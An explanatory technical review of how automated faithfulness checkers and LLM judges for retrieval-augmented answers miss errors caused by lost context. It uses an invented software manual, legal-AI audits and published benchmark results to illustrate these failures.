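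Sometimes even reading the whole cited case does not reveal that an answer is misleading. In a preliminary test, Lexis+ AI answered a question about abortion law by citing *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, which no court had overturned. The answer relied on that case's description of an older case, *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the US Supreme Court overruled in 2022 in a separate decision. Checking the answer against all of *Reynolds* could still lead to approval unless the check also included the later history of every case that *Reynolds* relies on.

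Westlaw marks cases that are no longer good law with a red flag. Its AI tool repeatedly stated overruled rules without citing any case for them, so the researchers suspected that it left out citations to flagged cases but still used their text. If so, the safeguard made things worse by removing the citation that would have alerted a lawyer to the problem.

These results are now out of date. The researchers ran their tests between March and May 2024, and LexisNexis released a second version of its tool soon afterwards.

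### Newer legal studies

The newer studies use systems that researchers assembled themselves, so they are not audits of deployed products. But they use more recent models and make it easier to see how the system produced each answer.

*How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) tested eight systems, each pairing one of two search methods with one of four language models. The test used 317 questions about the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, and a national civil code in French. Depending on the system and the body of law, between 8.3% and 48.3% of the answers contained at least one claim that the evidence did not support. The lowest rate came from a system using GPT-5 and the highest from one using Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model.

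The figures need some caution because two of them are inconsistent. On a stricter measure, the system with the 8.3% rate had outright contradictions in 16.6% of its answers to the same questions. The 8.3% comes from a broader measure that is supposed to include contradictions, so it should be at least as high. The two measures were probably based on different judgements.

The measures may also fail to detect when an answer omits exceptions, which are important in the GDPR. The first paragraph of Article 9 prohibits processing health data and the second lists ten exceptions, so an answer based only on the first could be well supported but badly misleading. Questions about jurisdiction or time might have revealed more such errors, but the set contains only three of these questions, and Das and colleagues left them out of their comparison of question types.

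*CanLegalRAGBench* (Zhao, Taranukhin and colleagues, 2026) used 532 questions about Canadian case law. In every set-up, an LLM judge found that at least 20% of the claims in the answers were unsupported by the source documents. To find out why, the researchers examined 25 unsupported claims from one model, Gemma, which had received only documents that experts considered relevant.

The 25 claims received 26 labels because one claim had two problems. Three of the labels were for "hierarchical flattening", which means treating a minority opinion, a non-binding remark or reasoning about one set of facts as authoritative law. In the example given, an answer mistook the minority opinion for the majority's in *Canada v. Vavilov*, a Supreme Court of Canada decision. This confirms that the error occurs, but one example and three labels are far too few to estimate how often.

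The sampling may also have hidden such errors, because the researchers examined only claims that the judge had already marked as unsupported. An accurate copy of a sentence from a minority opinion would probably have passed the judge and been left out of the sample. About 40% of the 25 sampled claims were harmless text, such as introductions and conclusions, that the judge had penalised unnecessarily. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluation largely ignored dates and the authority of different courts.

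### The seizure snippet

The best-known incidents with AI in legal work involve fabrication. For example, one New York lawyer faced sanctions for citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. Errors caused by missing context are harder to expose, so press reports probably underrepresent them.

Google sometimes displays a passage from a web page above its search results, in a box called a featured snippet. In 2021, a snippet about seizures reportedly presented a list of things not to do as instructions to follow. This kind of error can happen without a language model inventing or rephrasing anything. If a web page has "Do not" in a heading and "hold the person down" in the list below it, software that copies only the list reverses the advice.

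The consequences could be serious, because someone searching for this information may be standing next to a person having a seizure. *First Aid for Seizures*, a page from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, lists holding the person down among the actions to avoid. The warning appears in both the heading and the list item, "Don't hold the person down", so the advice would still be correct if a search engine copied the item without its heading.

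## How entailment-based checks reach a verdict

Most automatic checks cut the source into pieces, compare each piece with each claim in the answer, and combine the results into a verdict. This can lose context, such as a heading that gives a passage its meaning. The rule for combining the results determines whether a correction or a limit elsewhere in the document affects the verdict.

### Keeping only the best match

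SummaC is an early method of this kind, and later checkers build on it. Laban and colleagues designed it for summaries in 2021, when NLI models judged pairs of sentences well but long documents badly. In their example, a model given a whole four-sentence document and a three-sentence summary assigned a 0.91 probability of entailment, although nothing in the document supported the summary's last sentence. When the model compared the sentences in pairs, it rejected that sentence.

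The basic version has four steps:

1. Split the document and the summary into sentences.
2. For every pair, have an NLI model estimate E(i, j), the probability that document sentence i entails summary sentence j.
3. For each summary sentence, keep the highest of these probabilities.
4. Average the results over the N summary sentences.

As a formula:

score = (1 ÷ N) × Σ max E(i, j), with the maximum over document sentences i and the sum over summary sentences j

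In the example, the highest probabilities were 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, so the score was 2.01 ÷ 3 = 0.67. Without the unsupported sentence, it would have been 0.985.

Step 3 discards context. For the summary sentence that scored 0.99, the other three document sentences scored 0.02, 0.00 and 0.00. The result would have been the same whether those three were unrelated to the statement or withdrew it. The NLI model also estimates the probability of contradiction for every pair, but the basic version doesn't use it. Ignoring the other sentences is often reasonable for a news story, because one sentence is usually enough to support a fact and reporters rarely withdraw a statement a few paragraphs later. Manuals and laws are more likely to state something in one place and limit or replace it in another.

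A more elaborate version of SummaC uses every document sentence. It sorts the entailment probabilities for each summary sentence into 50 bins, and a small trained component turns the histogram into a score. But the histogram records only how many sentences fall into each bin, so a notice that withdraws a statement counts the same as an irrelevant sentence. Laban and colleagues also tried adding the contradiction probabilities but had little reason to keep them, since this made their best system slightly worse and two others slightly better.

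They also tried larger pieces, including non-overlapping blocks of two sentences. In the Tern manual, where each section is one sentence, this would put the warning in section 2 and the bad password advice in section 3 into different blocks. It would also separate the condition in section 4 from the instruction to erase the disk in section 5. Only the sentence about encryption would stay with its scope clause.

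Lattimer, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Fast and Accurate Factual Inconsistency Detection Over Long Documents*, argue that splitting a document into sentences loses context, so they use much larger chunks. They ask a language model whether each chunk implies a sentence from the answer, convert the model's scores for "yes" and "no" into a probability, and keep the highest probability across the chunks. They were mainly concerned about correct statements that score too low because their support is spread over several sentences. A statement can still score too high if its qualification is in another chunk, because only the highest-scoring chunk counts. The yes-or-no question also doesn't distinguish a chunk that contradicts the statement from one that is unrelated to it.

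### Looking for contradictions

Some checkers also search for text that contradicts the claim. Schuster, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Stretching Sentence-pair NLI Models to Reason over Long Documents and Clusters*, select the few sentences that most strongly entail a claim and the few that most strongly contradict it. They join the two groups and run the NLI model again on the combined text, once in each order. The combined text can then include both an old statement and its replacement.

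The method is designed to skip neutral sentences. Schuster and colleagues point out that a sentence can closely resemble a claim without providing evidence about it, as when "We discuss later whether" precedes the claim. An obsolescence notice is also usually neutral, so in a long manual it would reach the second reading only if its contradiction score were among the highest.

A newer method gives contradiction the same weight as support. In the system that Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar (2026) describe in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection*, a language model first copies up to ten claims from the answer, word for word. The software then divides the document into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 parts, which gives at most 31 overlapping chunks. An NLI model compares each claim c with every chunk k, and the software computes:

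Score(c) = max P(entailment | k, c) − max P(contradiction | k, c)

The two maximums are independent, so the support can come from one chunk and the contradiction from another. In the researchers' example, a mayor spoke in favour of extending a railway line, but an answer claims she opposed it. The strongest support for this claim is 0.18 and the strongest contradiction is 0.86, so the claim scores −0.68.

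For an answer with n claims, the software combines the scores with a geometric mean, which is the nth root of their product:

hallucination score = 1 − (Score(c₁) × … × Score(cₙ))^(1/n)

If any claim scores zero or less, the hallucination score is 1. The software flags an answer as a hallucination if its hallucination score is 0.5 or more.

The formula has no term for the neutral probability. If every chunk is neutral towards a claim, the claim scores close to zero and the software correctly treats it as unsupported. But if one chunk entails the claim, neutral chunks can't lower the claim's score, even if one of them withdraws the supporting passage.

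### A worked example

Suppose a system answers, "The Recover menu restores deleted files." The invented probabilities below are for this answer when it is checked against section 1 of the Tern manual and against two versions of the notice in section 6.

| Text | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1: "The Recover menu restores deleted files." | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Short notice: "Section 1 is obsolete." | 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.03 |
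| Full notice: "Section 1 is obsolete: Tern no longer has a Recover menu, and users now restore files from the Tern website." | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.94 |

If no other chunk has a higher probability of entailment or contradiction, the basic version of SummaC gives the answer a score of 0.97 with either notice, because section 1 is the best match both times.

With the short notice, the decomposed-entailment score is 0.97 − 0.03 = 0.94. The hallucination score is therefore 0.06, and the answer passes. The notice doesn't mention menus or files, so it contains nothing for the NLI model to classify as a contradiction. With the full notice, the decomposed-entailment score falls to 0.97 − 0.94 = 0.03, the hallucination score rises to 0.97, and the software flags the answer.

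The largest of the 31 possible chunks is the whole document, but including it doesn't solve the problem of the short notice. Tern's eight sentences produce 15 different chunks, and only the whole manual contains both section 1 and section 6. A perfectly accurate model should label this chunk neutral, because the manual withdraws the instruction without stating whether the menu still works. But the software would still take the 0.97 from the chunk that contains only section 1. A longer manual might not fit into the NLI model, in which case the software would cut off the end.

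The full notice can also fail to change the verdict if the answer contains enough other claims. If the answer makes five more claims that each score 0.94, the geometric mean of all six is about 0.53, so the hallucination score is 0.47 and the answer passes. The automatic flag isn't triggered because the contradicted claim's score, 0.03, is above zero. If the contradiction had scored 0.98 instead of 0.94, the claim's score would have fallen below zero and the software would have flagged the answer regardless of the other claims. A small difference between two uncertain estimates can therefore decide the verdict.

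Subtracting the contradiction probability also lowers the scores of correct answers. Suppose the system answers, "Tern no longer has a Recover menu." The full notice entails this, but section 1 contradicts it by saying that the menu restores files, which implies that the menu exists. If the probabilities are again 0.97 and 0.94, the correct answer gets the same score of 0.03 as the obsolete one, and the software flags both. The score reflects a conflict in the manual, but the formula doesn't account for which section takes precedence.

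### Rereading the retrieved text

An LLM judge can do something that a comparison of maximum scores can't: it can read the notice and the instruction together and work out how one affects the other. The checker that Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) present in *RT4CHART* uses such a judge in two rounds:

1. A language model splits the answer into claims without seeing the retrieved text.
2. Software divides the retrieved text into overlapping windows, by default of 25 sentences with 10 sentences shared between neighbours.
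3. The judge labels each claim as entailed, contradicted or not in context, separately for each window.
4. Software merges the labels for each claim. The claim is contradicted if any window contradicts it. Otherwise it is entailed if any window entails it, and not in context if none does.
5. The judge reads all the retrieved text and gives each claim a final label. If the first round found support or a contradiction, the judge also receives that window as a hint.
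6. Software labels the answer as contradicted if any claim is contradicted. Otherwise it is not in context if any claim is not in context, and entailed only if every claim is entailed.

Step 4 handles the two notices about the Recover menu the same way the subtraction does. If the full notice and section 1 are in different windows, the notice's window contradicts the answer and section 1's window entails it, and contradiction takes priority. The short notice, in its own window, leads to "not in context", so the claim is provisionally entailed because of the support from section 1.

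If a claim is provisionally labeled as entailed, the judge must examine the supporting window within the full text in step 5 and either keep or revise the label. A judge that recognizes that "Section 1 is obsolete" refers to section 1 could then revise the label.

In the researchers' main example, this second reading finds support that the first round missed. An answer claims that verified new users can get one seven-day extension of a free trial. One sentence in the source limits the extension to the free-trial plan, another restricts eligibility to new users with a verified identity, and a third gives the length. The first round finds no adequate support because its windows are only two sentences long, so none contains all three. The judge finds the support by combining the sentences. Recognising that a later notice removes support also requires combining sentences, but the judge has to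 look for a problem with a claim that already seemed settled.

The verdict depends on the search because the judge reads only the retrieved text. If the search returned section 1 but not section 6, the judge would read section 1 twice and approve the answer both times.

Even when the search returns the right text, the judge can miss a change in certainty, such as when the answer states a tentative claim as fact. It also sometimes flags faithful answers when the retrieved passages conflict. Both weaknesses matter for detecting lost context, because limits often appear as cautious wording and corrections always conflict with the text they replace.

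### Splitting an answer into claims

Several of these checks first split the answer into separate claims, a step called claim decomposition, because an error in one part can otherwise go unnoticed among correct statements. Ragas illustrates this with the answer "Einstein was born in Germany on 20th March 1879". The source supports the country but gives the date as 14 March, so only one of the two claims passes and the answer scores 0.5.

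However, a claim can become too small to identify who it is about. In *Molecular Facts*, Gunjal and Durrett (2024) give the example of a claim that Ann Jansson won a medal at the 1986 European Athletics Championships, taken from an answer about a Swedish footballer. A checker that sees only the claim could approve it using evidence about a different Ann Jansson.

The remedy is decontextualisation, which means adding enough information for the claim to stand alone. Gunjal and Durrett set two conditions for a good rewrite:

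- Decontextuality: read alone, the claim has the same meaning as it had in the answer.
- Minimality: among the rewrites that achieve this, the best is the one that the largest number of evidence documents fully support.

"Ann Jansson, the Swedish footballer" meets both conditions. Adding her date of birth would identify her more precisely, but many documents about her career don't mention it, so a checker might reject a true claim about a medal because it couldn't confirm the date. In a test with constructed evidence, an average of 6% of the claims rewritten by two simpler methods contained added details that could obscure the source of an error.

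Decontextualisation restores what the claim meant in the answer using information from the answer and the user's prompt, so it can't supply a scope clause that the answer left out. Gunjal and Durrett's method also assumes that the ambiguity usually concerns a single name, and it relies on the language model having learned that several people or places share that name. A model is unlikely to have learned which features an imaginary company reserves for its Business edition.

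Liu, Thoma and Rettinger (2026), in *TriQua*, keep limits attached to a claim by storing them separately. Their software turns each fact into a base triple of subject, relation and object, and adds qualifiers for such things as time, place or conditions. From a sentence about the population of France, it extracts:

- Base triple: France, has population of, 64.5 million
- Qualifier: time, 2026
- Qualifier: excludes overseas departments

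Each triple and each qualifier counts as one unit, and the score is the fraction of units that the source supports. If the source supported everything except the year, the sentence would score 2 ÷ 3 = 0.67. A method that checks the sentence as a single claim would give it 0, and one that drops the qualifiers would give it 1.

This preserves any limit that the answer states but can't add a missing one. As in the test of verbatim quotations, a judge that receives only section 8 of the Tern manual would penalise the more careful answer. It would give "Tern encrypts every copy" a score of 1, but would probably give the same claim with the qualifier "in the Business edition" a score of 0.5.

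Partial credit is also a poor measure of harm. If an answer recommends erasing the disk "on any computer" with error 12, the base triple may pass while the qualifier fails. The answer then gets half credit, even though the false qualifier could lead a user to erase a healthy disk.

### Supported claims that don't belong together

Even a correct split can hide a misleading combination. A longer Tern manual might have one chapter on the Business edition and another on the Home edition, with each chapter naming its edition only on its opening page. A page in the first chapter reads "Tern makes a backup every hour", and a page in the second reads "Tern costs three dollars a month."

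A system that retrieves both pages might answer that Tern makes a backup every hour and costs three dollars a month. If the answer is split into two claims, it gets a perfect score because each claim has a perfect match, even though no edition offers both. SummaC, the decomposed-entailment score and the typical faithfulness score all choose the evidence for each claim independently, without requiring the supporting passages to be about the same edition, year or group of people.

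An answer can still mislead when all its claims are true of the same thing. Suppose an answer about the drug trial reports that the researchers compared the drug with a placebo and that seventy per cent of the patients on the drug improved. Both claims pass the check, but the answer omits the placebo result. Mentioning the comparison makes this omission more misleading, because readers will expect the answer to include the placebo result if it was just as good.

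### What an LLM judge receives

Developers often use a ready-made LLM judge instead of building a checker. The problems such a judge can detect depend first on the text the developer gives it. Ragas' faithfulness measure takes the user's question, the response and a list of retrieved contexts. A developer can use a small classifier instead of the judge to compare the response's claims with those contexts, but the classifier receives the same contexts.

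Databricks' *RetrievalGroundedness judge* likewise assesses whether the supplied context, from a RAG system or another tool, supports a response. In Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG*, the developer supplies reference texts called "facts", and one or more of them must wholly entail each claim in the answer. A broad answer about encryption would satisfy even this strict rule, because section 8 wholly entails the claim that Tern encrypts every copy.

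Microsoft separates unsupported content from missing content. According to its *Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) evaluators (classic)*, the groundedness evaluator measures precision, meaning that the response contains nothing from outside the given context. Its judge scores responses from 1 to 5, and by default 3 or higher passes. Microsoft's current list of evaluators also describes groundedness relative to the retrieved context.

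A separate evaluator measures completeness by comparing the response with a reference answer, not with the source document. It could penalise an answer about encryption that leaves out the Business edition if someone had already read the manual and written the limit into the reference answer. That works for a fixed set of test questions, but users' new questions don't come with reference answers.

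A developer can supply more text under any of these designs. According to AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses*, Amazon's check evaluates all the supplied sources together and accepts up to 100,000 characters, or roughly 17,000 words. Many manuals would fit. The judge would then have both the obsolete instruction and the notice, but would still need to recognise that a sentence in the document may no longer apply. If the judge is prompted only to check whether the text contains support for the claim, it could accept the claim because section 1 supports it.

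Researchers who test judges often leave out this difficulty on purpose. In *Towards Lighter and Robust Evaluation for Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Ispas, Simon and colleagues (2025) had a language model split each answer into statements and mark each one as passed or failed against a context passage. They focused mainly on cases where the answering model had received the correct passage, so they could attribute any error to the model rather than the search. This sensibly isolates one part of the system, but a judge could do well on such a test without having to notice that a passage lacks its context.

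### Chains of agents

Research agents add more steps between the document and the reader. In the systems that Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) study in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, a searcher extracts or summarises web pages, a researcher turns the results into notes, and an orchestrator writes the final report from those notes. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues compare this process to the game of telephone, in which a whispered message changes as it passes from player to player.

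Tern's encryption sentence could pass through such a system as follows:

1. The searcher copies "Tern encrypts every copy before the copy leaves the computer."
2. The researcher writes "Tern encrypts all its backups."
3. The orchestrator writes "Customers get encrypted backups with every edition of Tern."

If each agent checks its text only against the previous step, both the researcher's note and the orchestrator's sentence pass. But the manual supports the final claim only for the Business edition. If every step, including the first, satisfied strict entailment, the manual would entail the final claim. Here the copied sentence is missing its scope clause, so the later checks start from a broader statement than the manual makes.

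Hirsch and colleagues want to find which agent introduced an error, so they test each agent mainly against its own inputs, which they assume are faithful to the original sources. An LLM judge extracts the text that supports a sentence, checks whether that text is sufficient, and then checks whether the citations have been preserved. To trace an error in the finished report to its origin, the researchers repeat this process backwards, one agent at a time.

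A different test for copied snippets checks whether the whole source document supports the snippet. Of the 189 snippets sampled from Nvidia's AI-Q, 3.8% failed, as did 6.4% of the 110 from another system, MS-Agent. These figures reflect lost context more closely than an ordinary faithfulness score does, but they depend on the judge noticing that the document limits the snippet's claim, even though it also contains the snippet word for word. Human annotators validated the method on sentences that agents had written, not on copied snippets.

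The agents made many more errors when they combined sources. In AI-Q, 62.0% of the sampled sentences in summaries of several documents had a mistake, counting missing and incomplete citations. Hirsch and colleagues then tried two interventions. One replaced the researcher's notes with raw snippets, and the other told the orchestrator not to use uncited information. The interventions led to a 5% increase in the share of claims supported by the cited sources. Raw snippets remove one opportunity to change the wording, but they don't restore a missing scope clause.

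## Whether the checks catch lost context

To test a checker, researchers run it on answers that people have already labelled as supported or unsupported. Precision is the share of flagged answers that contain an error, and recall is the share of errors that the checker flags. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, and a perfect score is 1. These scores depend on which errors the answers contain and whether the labellers noticed them.

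### What the test collections contain

Oukelmoun and colleagues tested their decomposed-entailment method on four collections, using three small language models in turn to extract the claims. The table gives the best result for each collection.

| Collection | Content | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QAGS-CNN/DM | News summaries | 0.643 | 0.961 | 0.771 |
| FalseSum | Summaries with altered facts | 0.593 | 0.952 | 0.731 |
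| PubMedQA | Answers to biomedical questions | 0.512 | 0.977 | 0.672 |
| TofuEval | Summaries of dialogues | 0.224 | 0.944 | 0.362 |

The method beat others that use similar computing resources on every benchmark except PubMedQA, where simpler methods sometimes did as well or better. It caught nearly every labelled error but raised many false alarms. On TofuEval, more than three quarters of its flags were wrong. The false alarms are partly by design, because the method fails an answer if even one claim is contradicted.

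Oukelmoun and colleagues describe no category for lost context in any of the four collections. FalseSum is the clearest case because its errors come from changing facts in a summary so that it no longer matches the source, whereas a lost-context error matches its passage. A checker could get a perfect score on FalseSum and still approve the advice to use Tern's obsolete Recover menu. The labels also cover whole responses, so a checker that rejects a bad answer is scored as correct even if it flagged the wrong claim.

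Missing context can cause false alarms too. Chunking separates pronouns from the names they refer to, and Oukelmoun and colleagues report that their method then finds contradictions that don't exist.

Yu and colleagues tested their two-round checker on two collections of RAG answers, RAGTruth++ (408 answers) and RAGTruth-Enhance (2,675 answers). Its F1 was 0.776 on RAGTruth++ and 0.845 on RAGTruth-Enhance, compared with 0.424 and 0.724 for the best competing method. They also ran the checker without the second round, in which the judge rereads each claim against all the retrieved text.

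| Collection | First round only: precision / recall / F1 | Both rounds: precision / recall / F1 |
|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth++ | 0.851 / 0.655 / 0.740 | 0.845 / 0.718 / 0.776 |
| RAGTruth-Enhance | 0.811 / 0.881 / 0.845 | 0.781 / 0.920 / 0.845 |

The second round improved F1 on only one collection but raised recall on both. An answer that passes the first round can fail the second only if the judge reverses a favourable verdict on at least one claim. The judge must therefore have reversed some verdicts when given the surrounding text, as a check for lost context has to do. Yu and colleagues list "locally entailed, globally overridden" claims among the failures that the second round should correct. But they do not score these claims separately, and the judge may simply have been stricter in the second round.

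The checker was weaker on contradictions. It identified only 40.9% of the answers labelled as contradicting the retrieved text, although it may have flagged some of the others as unsupported. A search for rebutting text depends on recognising contradictions.

A deeper problem is that these collections can penalize a checker for catching lost context. Yu and colleagues count only the retrieved text as evidence, so if a search missed Tern's obsolescence notice, the correct label for "Use the Recover menu" would be "entailed". A checker that read the rest of the manual and rejected the answer would lose points for a false alarm.

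### Labels that miss single errors

People who label answers also miss errors. When annotators rechecked the 408 answers in RAGTruth++, the number of marked errors rose from 86 to 865.

Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, suggest one reason. A summary is usually defined as faithful only if every sentence in it is faithful, so if one sentence in three is wrong, the summary should get 0, the lowest of its sentence scores. The researchers suspected that people instead form an overall impression, closer to the average of 0.67, and call the summary faithful.

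Researchers had five open-weight models judge every sentence in four widely used collections, then compared the human labels with the minimum and the average of the sentence scores. On two collections, the human labels correlated better with the average for all five models. On the other two, this was true for three of the five. The models also make mistakes, and a few wrong flags distort a minimum more than an average, so the researchers calculated how many mistakes would be enough to produce this pattern artificially. A manual check of 492 sentences found every model below that level.

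They also looked at summaries that people had labelled faithful but in which all five models had flagged at least one unsupported sentence. These made up between 2% and 40% of the summaries labelled faithful, depending on the collection. An annotator reviewed 78 flagged sentences from them and confirmed that 61 were unfaithful.

Annotators probably overlook lost-context errors easily. A hurried annotator may find a sentence from the answer in the source and not read on to the page where it is withdrawn. If the annotator then labels the answer "faithful", the test penalises a checker that found the error and rewards one that missed it by averaging. Zhang, Feng and Zhou found the same bias within single sentences in TofuEval, so some of the many false alarms the decomposed-entailment method raised there may be real errors that annotators missed.

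### Judges that don't notice missing context

The most direct evidence on missing context comes from mathematics. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (Feng, Mao and colleagues, 2026) studies autoformalisation, which means translating ordinary mathematical writing into a language that software can check, here Lean. A translation can pass the software's check and still mean something different from the original. Whether the meanings match often depends on definitions elsewhere in the textbook, much as the meaning of Tern's encryption sentence depends on an earlier scope clause.

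One item states that the angles at the base of an isosceles triangle are equal. The Lean version covers every triangle with two equal sides, including equilateral ones. This translation is faithful if "isosceles" means at least two equal sides, but too broad if it means exactly two, as in Euclid's definition. Without the definition, the right verdict is that the translation's faithfulness can't be determined.

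The researchers removed the informal context from 146 items. This made 85 undecidable, while a reader could still decide the other 61, which served as controls. Models received the same prompt for both kinds and could label any part of a translation undecidable. The table shows how often they recognised the 85 items as undecidable, averaged over three runs, and how often they judged the same items correctly with the original context restored.

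| Model | Recognised as undecidable | Correct with context restored |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 28.2% | 96.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 25.9% | 63.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.5% | 93.7% |
| GLM-5 | 14.5% | 65.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 8.6% | 94.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.4% | 94.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.6% | 91.4% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 1.6% | 82.4% |

Astra gave 255 verdicts on the undecidable items. It called the translation unfaithful 118 times, faithful 65 times and undecidable 72 times, so 71.8% of its verdicts were definite. It answered "faithful" in all three runs on the isosceles item.

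Astra often answered without the definition it needed, even when it could do the mathematics. For each of the 85 items, the researchers wrote a second context that reversed the correct verdict. On 52 items, Astra gave the correct verdict with either context in all three runs, but still gave a definite verdict every time the context was missing.

The scoring may make the models look slightly worse than they are. Researchers derived each verdict from the model's labels for parts of the translation, and one "unfaithful" label overrode any "undecidable" ones. A model that labeled one part "undecidable" because of the missing definition, but another part "unfaithful", therefore counted as giving a definite verdict. But the "unfaithful" label would have been unsupported, since the annotators had found no certain error in these items.

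A judge that checks an answer against a chunk also has to determine whether the chunk contains enough context. The results suggest that even a strong model will often guess the missing context and approve or reject the answer anyway. Most document checkers make this harder because they have no verdict for missing context. An NLI model's "neutral" label does not indicate that the text is incomplete.

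It is uncertain how far the percentages apply to other documents. The mathematical items were chosen because they have two reasonable readings, and many contain undefined symbols that should alert a careful reader. "Tern encrypts every copy" contains no such sign, so a judge might do worse with it. But judging a formal translation is a specialised task, and a model may be more cautious about an ordinary manual. The study also tests only missing definitions and assumptions, not passages that were withdrawn or quoted as mistakes.

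### More text does not always help

The obvious solution to missing context is to give the checker the whole source. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Detection and Interpretability Analysis of Quotation Errors by Large Language Models*, using 222 scientific citations that experts had compared with the cited papers. They asked models whether each paper supported the citing sentence, contradicted it or did neither. The "contradicted" label includes citations that the paper only partially supports, so a citation that leaves out the paper's limits on a claim would probably fall under it.

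The table shows results for one model, Qwen-Plus, with different parts of the cited paper. Scores are out of 100, and the overall score is the average F1 for the three labels.

| Text supplied | Overall | "Contradicted" only |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract | 35.91 | 15.64 |
| Abstract and the ten sentences most similar to it | 38.08 | 19.33 |
| Ten sentences most similar to the citing sentence | 38.14 | 19.58 |
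| Up to six passages from searches for support and refutation | 43.32 | 24.28 |
| Complete paper | 35.06 | 10.91 |

The model did worst when given the complete paper, both overall and on contradicted citations. It also had its best F1 for supported citations with the complete paper (82.59, compared with 76.89 for the abstract), so the extra text may have made it more likely to judge a citation as supported. A long paper contains more sentences that resemble a claim, so a model is more likely to find one that appears to support it. Huang and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

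The most successful search looked for evidence against the claim as well as for it. A language model first wrote an imaginary piece of evidence supporting the claim and another opposing it. The software then searched the paper three times, once with the claim and once with each piece of imaginary evidence. Searching with the opposing evidence could find a limitation that a search with the claim alone would miss.

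These results call for caution because the collection is small, contradicted citations were hard for every model, and the researchers tested the complete papers with only one model, from April 2025. On a second collection, SciFact, the same two-sided search did worse than the abstract with ten sentences added. But SciFact's annotators had read only the abstracts, so a checker that correctly rejected a claim because of something in the body of the paper could be marked wrong.

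Feng and colleagues' study also includes 460 items with the full context. Astra's overall verdicts on these were about 93% accurate, but it failed to locate 68.6% of the defects that involved context. Among items with at least one defect, it found every defect in only 34.3%. A checker may therefore reject an answer for one reason and overlook others, which is a problem if a system uses the checker's report to correct the answer.

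Some checkers deliberately consider only part of the document. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) includes a prompt for legal citations that tells the model to verify any quoted words and decide whether the specific cited pages support the claim. This prevents the model from approving a citation just because the case is on the right topic. In the test of verbatim clinical quotations, Zhang and colleagues told the judge to treat only the quotation as evidence. Both rules make it easier to find a citation that doesn't contain the claim, but they also stop the judge from using a later page that rejects the claim.

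Additional information can make a judge read less closely. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tested whether four judges could tell that a cited document had been replaced. When given a correct version of the publisher's record of replacements, they did nearly as well as software that looked up the answer. The researchers then deleted some replacements from the record. For those documents, the judges caught markedly fewer outdated citations than they had when given only the texts, and they usually didn't mention any conflict.

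This happened even when the record contained only the true statement that it listed no replacement. The judges apparently took the lack of an entry as evidence that the document was current. When the researchers added a warning that nobody had verified the record or that it had gaps, three judges largely returned to their earlier performance, including the same false alarms, and the fourth recovered only partly. The study concerns whole documents, but a manual's revision history could mislead a judge in the same way if it omitted a withdrawn section.

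### Methods that look for omissions

Other researchers have built systems that look directly for what a text leaves out, mostly to detect misinformation in the news. *Beware of deception* (Singamsetty, Madaan and colleagues, 2023), an early example, describes a model trained to sort political claims into true, half-true and false, using explanations written by the fact-checking website PolitiFact. One of the paper's examples of a half-truth is a headline that electronic gadgets are mandatory for a census, which omits that the government will provide them.

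The method kept two sentences from each explanation as evidence, the one that an NLI model most confidently labelled as entailment or contradiction and the one it most confidently labelled neutral. The researchers reasoned that hidden information often neither supports nor contradicts a claim. A short notice that a document is obsolete often does neither, too.

With this evidence, the model reached an F1 of 0.82 and recognised 408 of 481 half-true claims. But a human fact-checker had already found the omitted information and explained it in about six sentences. In a long manual, thousands of sentences would be neutral towards a claim, and the one classified as neutral with the most confidence would probably be irrelevant.

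*Latent Causal Void* (Li, Jian and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that identifies what information is missing. For each news item, the software retrieves three mainstream articles from the previous week. A language model compares every sentence of the item with each article and writes a short phrase naming a fact the sentence lacks, or reports that there is none. A second model uses these phrases to classify the item as real news or misinformation.

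The average F1 for the two classes was 0.786 on English items and 0.887 on Chinese ones. These scores were 0.026 and 0.028 higher than those of the method in *Reasoning About the Unsaid* (2025), which identifies omitted information and the intention behind the omission. When the researchers removed the phrases but kept the links to the articles, the scores fell by about 0.03, so naming the missing fact seems to help.

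A checker could make the same comparison between a retrieved passage and the rest of its document. However, the scores measure how well the software identifies misinformation, not how many of the omissions it found were real or important. *Reasoning About the Unsaid* also found omissions in genuine news, and genuine news simplified complex issues more often than misinformation did. Every sentence leaves out almost everything in a related article, so a checker for lost context would need to find the few omissions that change the answer.

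Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *What's Left Unsaid?*, tested this judgement more directly. They collected news previews, each a headline with a picture, and gave models each preview with its full article. The previews were factually correct, but half would leave readers with a substantially different impression than the article would. In one example, the preview suggests a crackdown on criminals, while the article reports public concern that the operations were affecting ordinary immigrants.

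The test set has 1,000 previews. The table shows the share of misleading previews that some of the models caught and the share of other previews that they wrongly flagged.

| Model | Misleading previews caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-7B | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 42% | 5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B with reasoning | 71% | 32% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B with reasoning | 79% | 40% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 76% | 4% |
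| Qwen3-VL-235B with reasoning | 76% | 19% |
| OMGuard | 88% | 16% |

LLaVA-7B approved every preview, although it had the full article each time. Reasoning helped the small Qwen model catch more misleading previews, but it also caused many more false alarms. In the large Qwen model, reasoning only added false alarms. The researchers attribute these to models treating minor, harmless differences as misleading.

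OMGuard is the small Qwen model with extra training. It writes down what a reader would understand from the preview alone, then what a reader would understand from the article, and compares the two. This resembles claim expansion, except that the model also has the whole article to compare with. After training, the small model was as accurate overall as the one with 235 billion parameters.

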